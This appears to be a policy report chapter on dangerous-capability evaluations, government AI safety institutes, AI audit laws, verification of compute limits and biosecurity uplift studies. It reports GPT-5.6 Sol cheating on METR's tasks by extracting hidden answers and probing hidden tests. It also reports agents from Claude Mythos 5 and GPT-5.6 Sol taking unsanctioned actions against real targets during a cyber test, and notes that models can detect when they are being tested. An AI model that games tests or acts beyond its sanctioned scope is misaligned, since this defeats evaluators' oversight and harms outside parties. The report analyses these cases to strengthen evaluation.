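The Code relies on evaluators being able to measure dangerous capabilities well enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how difficult such measurement has become.

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which a model's chance of completing the task falls to 50%. METR estimates it by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon is not how long the model can run. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

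GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated when METR (2026) evaluated it. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts.

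| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model could probably have completed some, but not all, of these tasks without cheating. Its horizon without cheating therefore probably lies between the first and last estimates, which differ by a factor of at least 24. By comparison, the Commission expects companies to estimate their training compute to within 30%.

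Suppose a company set a capability threshold at 40 hours, or one working week. The model would be below it if cheating counted as failure and above it under either of the other methods. The company's safeguards would depend on a scoring rule that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies. METR's usual method is reasonable for measuring whether a model can do a task as instructed. But a regulator worried about cyberattacks should not treat breaking into the hidden answers as merely a failure, because finding a way to do so is itself a relevant skill.

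The test also had too few long tasks. METR considers 270 hours far outside the range that its tasks can measure reliably. When it discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval. Adding longer tasks is expensive because someone has to design them and then time skilled people completing them, which may take days or weeks. Models can also often detect that they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test may not match their behaviour elsewhere.

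METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far ahead of others.

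That was a fair judgement about one model, but it is a poor substitute for a working test because the benchmark scores came from the company under evaluation. The trend is also least useful when a model departs from it, and detecting such departures is one of the main reasons to run a test.

METR also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. The Code requires that external evaluators reach their conclusions free from the company's control, but it allows confidentiality agreements to restrict what they report, so similar arrangements may well continue.

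### What a regulator can infer from a test

A model fails a dangerous capability evaluation if it does the dangerous tasks too well. A fail is usually stronger evidence than a pass, because a model that has completed a task without cheating can do that task, and better elicitation could only raise its score. The regulator still has to check whether the answers had leaked into the training data and whether the task was as hard as the real harm it represents.

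A company can also set a lower threshold as an early warning. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached such an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, though not the critical level. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. This is a good use of an imperfect test, because a false alarm does relatively little harm.

A passed test shows only that these evaluators could not get the model to do these tasks with the methods and time they had. GPT-4o failed all 100 trials of autonomous replication, although it completed some of the steps. If the trials were independent and equally difficult, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, and someone who ran the model 1,000 times might succeed 30 times. GPT-4o also failed all 10 trials of some machine learning tasks from METR. Under the same assumptions, its true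 success rate on those tasks could be as high as 26%.

Passing by a wide margin is much more informative, because uncertainty in the estimate matters much less when a model is far from any plausible danger level. METR estimated the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at between 75 and 350 minutes and judged it a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. That interval is also wide, but even its upper end is less than a working day. Even a result like this may not hold once the developer trains the model further or gives it new tools, and the Code requires an updated report when such changes are material.

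A test is saturated when a model succeeds at nearly everything in it, so the score can no longer distinguish that model from a better one. The regulator learns that the model can do at least the hardest tasks in the test, but not how much more it can do, so the test cannot support a claim that the model is safe.

Saturation could also undermine the Code's exemption for similarly safe models. If a reference model and its much more capable successor both score 99% on a benchmark, the successor could qualify because it scored no higher. The Code's requirement to use state-of-the-art benchmarks and consider other known differences should prevent this, but the company makes that assessment itself and then has to justify it to the AI Office.

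What happens after an inconclusive test depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the Code, a company must justify its claim that the risks are acceptable, and its safety margin must account for the possibility that the tests missed something. A result like GPT-5.6 Sol's should therefore lead the AI Office to demand other evidence or stronger safeguards. Under SB 53, the developer only has to follow its own framework, which might require nothing when a test is inconclusive.

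## Government AI safety institutes and the demand for evaluation science

Governments began paying for better tests of AI models before any of these laws required testing. In 2023, Britain's prime minister decided that the state should be able to judge the risks of advanced AI for itself, but it employed almost nobody with the skills to do so. He set up a taskforce that became the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and develops testing methods. Other countries soon set up similar institutes.

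### From one researcher to an institute

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, from May 2026, traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of development had surprised even them. The government had already announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, and after the meeting it chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth as its chair. The government modelled the taskforce on the country's Vaccine Taskforce, according to its announcement *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

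When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the science department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had three years of experience. By September, the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its team had more than 50 years of combined experience, and claimed to have increased the state's capacity "by an order-of-magnitude in just 11 weeks". The increase referred to hiring rather than results, since the taskforce had not yet published any tests.

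The taskforce argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". Its first partners included RAND and ARC Evals, and it cited ARC Evals' earlier work for OpenAI and Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who had founded ARC, joined the taskforce's advisory board. The government programme therefore has a documented link to the first dangerous capability evaluations, and it gave the same small group of researchers a powerful new partner.

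In November 2023, Technology Secretary Donelan told a House of Lords committee that the Frontier AI Taskforce was becoming a permanent AI Safety Institute (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). In May 2024 the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had over 30 technical researchers (*Our fourth progress report*, 2024). By mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

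The institute changed its name in February 2025. Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, said that "Security" better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In July 2026, Computer Weekly reported that the institute would move from the science department to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

### The American institute

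The Biden administration set up a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this as a pivot away from safety. In May 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of the institute's consortium of outside organisations. The consortium had grown to about 280 members, but NIST had published no records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. By October CAISI had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

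The British institute has nearly nine times the annual budget of the American centre. The New York Times reports about $10 million for the American centre in 2026, and the British institute's £66 million a year is about $88 million at the newspaper's exchange rate. The newspaper compares the $10 million with £360 million of British government backing, which exaggerates the gap because the £360 million evidently covers several years.

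Yet the smaller body had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement also covers new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and says that the government renegotiated earlier ones to fit its new priorities. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Experts from other agencies may take part.

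### Europe's tenders and the international network

The EU's AI Office has the legal power to evaluate a model itself when a company's answers are inadequate, which gives it a reason to want evaluation science. It has bought much of the necessary expertise. In 2025 it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety. Separate lots covered the four risks named in the Code of Practice, wider social risks, and software for testing AI agents. A contractor for one of these lots had to model how the harm might happen and build tests for it. The Office was therefore seeking some of the basic research that the Code's duties depend on.

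National institutes also needed comparable results. In its 2024 progress report, the British institute proposed a network that would share out the work and make it simpler for companies to deal with several governments. Governments launched one in San Francisco that November, with members including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the EU. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They found that small differences in method could change the results on the same model. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

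This was useful groundwork for regulation. If two governments can get different scores from the same model because they phrased the instructions differently, a company can reasonably dispute a decision based on either score.

### Software, statistics and grants

The British institute's most widely used product is probably Inspect, a software library made freely available in May 2024. An evaluator using Inspect supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow (which may include tools such as a web browser) and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the tasks and records each attempt. Another tester can rerun the same evaluation on a different model without rebuilding the surrounding software. METR moved its time-horizon tests from its own system to Inspect, which is better evidence of Inspect's value than the institute's own account.

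The institutes have also worked on how to report results. In 2025, researchers at the British institute published HiBayES, a method for evaluations with few runs. It pools information from related tasks, so the estimate for a task attempted only three times does not rest on those attempts alone. A 2026 NIST report distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a test from its likely accuracy on all questions of that kind. The second figure is more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample, but it is generally the one a regulator cares about.

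Other work came through grants. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million British programme offering up to £200,000 per project. The larger Alignment Project began in July 2025 with about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Its backers included the Canadian institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, so some of the money for this government programme came from the industry that the institute tests.

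### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The institute's cyber tests show what a well-funded government team can build and how quickly such tests can become outdated. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

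Each challenge tests a skill in isolation, but a real attacker has to carry out many steps in sequence across several machines. The institute therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

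A long chain of steps is hard to complete even for a model that is good at each one. A model with a 96% chance of success at every step and no ability to recover from errors would complete all 32 steps only about 27% of the time.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

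The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts in May and also completed the institute's second range, which the earlier version had failed to complete. The New York Times reported that by then models from both Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the 32 steps, and The Decoder says Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have saturated the institute's test environment.

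Ten attempts are too few to establish that the rise from 3 completions to 6 reflects a true doubling of the success rate. If both versions had been equally good, a gap at least that wide would still have appeared by chance more than a third of the time. Results on the second range are better evidence that the newer version had improved. For policy, the first completion mattered more than the exact rate, because an attacker who can easily retry needs to succeed only once.

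The range was also easier than most real targets. It had no active defenders, and actions that would have set off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The institute planned to test this on ranges with monitoring and real-time responses.

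### How much of the research did governments cause?

The British government had no AI evaluation programme before 2023, and three years later it was spending tens of millions of pounds a year on one. The programme published its first technical post in May 2024, followed by a regular series of papers and test results.

But counting papers is a poor way to measure the institute's effect. Its research leaders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and would presumably have kept publishing there. The count also leaves out much of the institute's research, which it shares only with certain government agencies and companies. A better measure is the work that would probably not exist without the institutes, though this can only be estimated roughly.

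| Work | What the government did | Would it probably exist anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release tests by government staff | Negotiated access and ran the tests | No |
| Inspect | Wrote the software and gave it away | Similar tools would, but perhaps not one that so many testers share |
| The Last Ones | Designed and built the range | Something like it, perhaps later |
| DualChem, a chemistry benchmark | Chose the subject and worked with the company that built it | Perhaps, on another subject |
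| Challenge Fund and Alignment Project | Paid outside researchers | Much of it, on a smaller scale |

DualChem, a test that Scale AI developed with the American centre, is the best-documented case of a government changing what a company worked on. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as 600 questions on chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. The head of policy at Scale, which builds data and tests for AI, said the company had asked which area of national security to start with and the government had picked chemistry. The government did not pay Scale for the work, because under this kind of research agreement US agencies can contribute staff and facilities but not money. Scale had a commercial reason to agree, as it hopes to build similar tests in other fields.

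The grant programmes may mainly have paid for more of the work researchers were already doing on alignment and the misuse of AI. That can be worth the money, but it is weaker evidence that the institute set the direction of research.

The institutes may have had more influence on the developers. In the New York Times report, the leader of the British team that attacks models' safeguards says companies try to fix the weaknesses the team finds and report back. His team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. An outside researcher might have found the same flaw but would have been less likely to see the model before release.

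Despite this spending, the science of evaluation is still weak. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, argues that researchers do not yet know how to test even the simplest AI systems effectively. Testing groups of agents instead of single models adds more sources of variation to every result.

### Access that others can withdraw

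The British institute has no power to demand access to a model. In 2023 the leading companies promised its predecessor "deep model access", and the institute now says it has privileged access to their development approaches. But the New York Times reports that its researchers are not told how the top models are trained. Both accounts could be true if companies discuss their safety methods but keep their training methods secret. If the newspaper is right, there is still much that the institute cannot check.

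The arrangement worked well for a while. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But in September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, telling a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the US had the model. However, the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it.

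Later that month, Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that the US administration had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request. Britain's access therefore depends on the goodwill of the US government as well as the companies, and a larger budget cannot change that.

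The institute had regained at least some of its access by October. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, and he acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

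Britain could pass a law requiring developers to give access for testing before they sell a model there, but this would help only partly, because a developer could release the model elsewhere first and the US government could still object. The American centre is in a stronger position, despite having a ninth of its British counterpart's budget, because the leading Western developers are under US jurisdiction.

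### Scarce talent and the turn to security

Governments that hire evaluators may take them from the groups that would otherwise check both companies and governments. The British taskforce's early recruits had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft, and at independent safety groups: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Apart from senior leaders, the institute's staff can earn at most £145,000 a year. The New York Times reported that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join, but the salary cap probably makes it easier to recruit from universities and charities than from companies.

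Independent groups do lose researchers to the institute, though a researcher inside government may get access to models that no charity could obtain. Outsiders also get some of the benefit through free tools such as Inspect. The loss would be more worrying if the institute kept most of its work private, because the independent groups would then lose the researchers' findings too.

The move toward security is clearer in the institutes' names than in the British institute's research. The British institute's first partners included the Collective Intelligence Project, which seconded its two founders to develop tests of AI's social effects. Its 2025 change of name made security the priority, but its 2026 research list still included alignment, human control of AI, influence on people's opinions and society's resilience. In the United States, NIST presented the 2026 agreements as national security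 testing, although its reorganised consortium kept a group on bias and the limitations of generative tools.

The narrower focus can leave common harms to other bodies. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons in May 2026 that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should reconsider its voluntary approach. The minister replied that many of the images were already illegal. That is a fair point about enforcement, but Dodds had also identified a limit of the institutes, which can find a problem before release but have no power to stop the release.

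### When a test causes harm

Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that the British institute ran a cyber evaluation 122 times on seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations outside the test. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its security team noticed unusual activity on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

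Narayan told The Indian Express that "the actions failed". The institute gave a less reassuring account, saying that the most serious attempts had failed but some actions had a limited effect in the real world.

The institute had given the agents internet access, to match what a real attacker would have, and had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* lists other causes the institute identified. The evaluation had no live monitoring, the agents were more persistent than expected, and the tasks were nearly impossible, which may have pushed the agents toward unusual methods.

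This is a hard problem for evaluation science because the choices that made the test dangerous also made it informative. Models had become too capable for the easier ranges, so evaluators needed harder, more realistic ones. Cutting off all internet access would have been safer but would probably have understated what an attacker could do with the same model.

The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October, about two months after the incident, it had resumed most of its testing.

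The institute kept its political support after the incident. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October that the institute would receive an additional £120 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) adds that the same Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

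## Audit duties and the demand for ways to verify developers' claims

Government institutes mostly test the models that companies agree to share, and they can confirm little of what a developer says about its own conduct. In 2026 two American states and the White House turned to private auditors and evaluators to fill that gap. Verification would be harder under proposals to slow AI development, because governments would have to check on each other.

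### Reporting, auditing and verifying

Suppose a developer says that its new model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, just under the American threshold of 10^26. If the law requires only a report, the public can rely only on the developer's word and whatever deterrent the penalty for lying provides.

An auditor compares the developer's figure with chip-hours, cloud bills and training logs, and questions the engineers. This should catch honest mistakes and most careless lies. But the developer supplies the records, so the auditor may never learn of a second data centre the developer left out.

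A rival state can rely on even less. A government that wants to cheat may control the records, the staff and the buildings, and no court is likely to punish it. Its rival therefore needs evidence that is hard to forge, such as satellite images or readings from its own instruments. It also needs some assurance that no secret training run is happening elsewhere in the country. The inspected state will worry that inspectors are there to steal its models.

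### What the new American measures cover

| Measure | What outsiders check | Who checks | Standard | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | An auditor the developer hires each year from 2028 | "Generally accepted auditing standards" and best practices | Criteria for an adequate framework or test |
| California AB 1405 | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Registered auditors only, from 2029 | Industry standards, where available | Many of those standards; any new duty to have an audit |
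| California SB 813 | Risks from an AI system | Organisations that the state designates | Methods each applicant proposes, under state criteria due by 2028 | The criteria; any duty to use these organisations |
| White House accord | Whether safety controls work as intended | An auditor or evaluator that works with the company | Best practices the companies will agree on | The agreed practices; any legal penalty |
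| Anthropic's evaluators | Risks, incidents and safety practices | METR, with others in narrower roles | No common standard | A standard; selection by someone other than Anthropic |
| OpenAI's evaluators | Subjects agreed with each assessor | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | No common standard | A standard; the employee-level access OpenAI pledged |

SB 315 is the only one of these that requires developers to be audited, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to do so. The bill was enacted as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires large developers to file disclosure statements from January 2027. The audits and the frameworks they cover start a year later. The law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB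 53.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from requiring companies to document their safety processes to requiring them to show that the processes work.

That is a gain, but "generally accepted auditing standards" mostly govern how an auditor plans the work, gathers evidence and stays independent, and do not specify how much testing for biological risk is enough. A financial auditor can use detailed accounting rules to decide whether a company has recorded a sale correctly, while an AI auditor in Illinois has the Act's list of subjects and whatever the developer wrote in its framework. If the developer commits to a specific test in its framework, the auditor can look for the logs and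 confirm that the dates and model versions match, but a vague commitment leaves little to check. An auditor could borrow more specific standards from the EU's Code of Practice, but the Act does not require this.

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The Act does not specify whether "materials" include access to the model, which an auditor would need to rerun a test. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

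The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and payment must not depend on the result. But the developer picks the auditor and can pick a different one the next year. Laws with these thresholds cover only a handful of companies, so an auditor who specialises in frontier models will have very few potential clients and good reason to avoid upsetting any of them.

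### California regulates the auditors first

California passed two related bills in September 2026. AB 1405 (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) sets up a public registry of auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. They must disclose the standards they apply, their basis for claiming that their methods are accurate, and what each audit did not cover, and they may not audit their own work.

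The legislature weakened one safeguard. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could join the company soon after finishing.

Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". That qualification supports much of the opponents' case. According to a hearing summary from Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a registry would "breed distrust". She was right about the standards, but a registry that requires auditors to publish their methods could also help a standard emerge, since regulators and customers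 could then compare those methods.

SB 813 addresses the missing standards more directly. Its enacted text (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Applicants must propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law creates demand for technical work because the agency has to judge methods that researchers are still developing.

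However, developers have little reason to use these organisations. Early drafts protected a company with a certified model if someone sued it for harm, first with a defence against liability and then with a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care. In the final text, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The law also states that no developer has to undergo an audit, and the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary.

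Illinois developers must start hiring auditors on the day California's criteria are due, a year before the registry has to open. The first auditors will therefore probably have to devise much of the method themselves.

### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. For standards, the companies agreed only to meet regularly to develop them.

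Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Anthropic and OpenAI had already pledged to go further. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Both companies have since linked their evaluator programmes to the accord, but it can hardly have prompted the pledges, which came 17 days earlier.

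Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had begun working with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may question those redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

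This is much better access than METR had when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. But METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Without the architecture, it may be unable to check a training compute figure using the number of parameters, though it could still use chip-hours if it can see the logs. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs permission to publish.

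OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Evaluators can depend on a company for more than access. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. Few non-profits could have paid for that much computing themselves. The investigation also relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. This dependence doesn't show that METR got anything wrong.

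### Checking an agreement to slow down

In July 2026 the letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to deliberately pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Embedded evaluators could help show whether one company had kept a promise to slow down, but they would do little to reassure the US and Chinese governments about laboratories in each other's countries.

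Most research on verification between states predates the letter and assumes a simpler rule, such as a ban on undeclared training runs above a compute threshold. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and three colleagues, reviews ten methods. Some of these work remotely, some need the other state's permission, and some depend on special features in chips. The table covers the main proposals except those that depend on chip features.

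| Method | What it could detect | What it could miss | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring data centres and comparing them with chip sales | Chips missing from the declared total | Smuggled or miscounted chips | Simple in principle, but complete chip records do not exist |
| On-site inspection | False declarations, extra chips, altered cabling | What the chips are computing | Familiar from arms control, new to AI |
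| Satellite and power monitoring | Large undeclared sites | Small sites, and the purpose of any site | Usable now for the largest sites |
| Network monitoring | Many chips exchanging data as they do in training | Training methods that need little communication | Early designs |
| Checks on declared training runs | False claims about how a developer trained a model | Runs that nobody declared | Experiments on small models |

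Analysts can already use satellite images and building permits to find data centres big enough for large training runs, but they cannot tell from the outside whether a site is training a model or answering customers' questions. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, completing 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 chips, which would draw roughly 40 megawatts with their servers and cooling. If the run were split across ten sites of 4 megawatts each, the sites would look quite ordinary.

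Counting chips has a similar weakness. If a country owned three million chips, a 1% counting error could hide 30,000 of them, which is enough for that run.

Chips training the same model normally have to exchange updates constantly, and network monitoring would make use of this. Inspectors could attach devices to the cables between groups of chips to detect this traffic or limit how much data can pass. However, Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2023 that a method called DiLoCo matched ordinary training on a small language model with 500 times less communication. If such methods work well for frontier models, they will weaken network monitoring and make it easier to spread a training run over several small sites.

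Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) offers the most detailed proposal for checking a declared training run. Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were processing, and the developer would keep a full log of the training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, match their records to the log, and rerun short stretches of the training to check that they produce the weights the developer claims.

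Checking a random sample of chips keeps this work manageable. If 1% of the chips had worked on a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The sample has to come from a complete list of chips, so the method depends on the chip count. Rerunning the training also exposes secret data and weights to whoever does it, unless it is done on computers that both sides trust. The results rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. Inspectors must therefore allow for small differences, but not differences large enough to hide cheating. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested checks of this kind on language models in 2023 and caught a wide range of attempted deceptions, but the models were tiny by frontier standards.

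Mauricio Baker, Lennart Heim and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI through several overlapping methods, including monitoring devices and whistleblower protections. They also found that many of the necessary technologies had not yet been built or tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

A limit on the pace of automated AI development would be harder to verify than a cap on training runs. AI agents that design experiments and write code run on finished models, so their work may look much like an ordinary commercial service. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to know what the agents were working on, which is among a developer's most valuable secrets.

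### The precedent of nuclear test monitoring

Governments have previously funded research to develop verification methods they lacked. When the United States and the Soviet Union began test-ban talks in 1958, seismologists could not reliably distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes. The American government responded by funding a large research programme, Vela Uniform, and a worldwide network of standard seismometers. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and a 1996 treaty, which has never entered into force, would ban all nuclear explosions. Better seismology made these wider bans easier to check, though their timing depended on politics.

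The comparison supports spending money on verification before anyone has agreed on a treaty, but it is a poor guide to how well the spending would work. An underground explosion sends waves through rock that a foreign instrument can record without the tester's consent, whereas a training run's heat and electricity use look like those of any other large computing job. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires, so a monitoring system that catches every dangerous run today may miss some in a few years. A seismometer that can detect a one-kiloton explosion today will still be able to detect one ten years from now.

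## Language models, biological uplift studies and the 2023 US biosecurity provisions

In October 2023 President Biden ordered several measures against AI-assisted biological weapons, including a reporting threshold for models trained on biological data and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. At the time, nobody had published a controlled uplift study, an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with a model than with other resources such as the internet. The results of later studies are more mixed than the claims made in 2023.

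### The evidence available in 2023

The best-known early evidence came from a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate pathogens, outlined how a person might obtain them, and seldom refused to answer.

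Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents "widely accessible" once scientists had credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. Their exercise could not support so strong a claim. It included no laboratory work and no group working without chatbots, so nobody knows how much the same people would have found with a search engine in that hour. Soice and colleagues acknowledge much of this, calling the study a "qualitative classroom exercise" and noting that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process.

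The next month, Congress heard evidence from company red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that his company had spent six months studying the problem with biosecurity experts. He said models could already supply some of the steps missing from textbooks and search results, though incompletely and unreliably, and might supply all of them within two or three years. Anthropic kept the details private because they were sensitive, so outsiders could not check the finding or the forecast.

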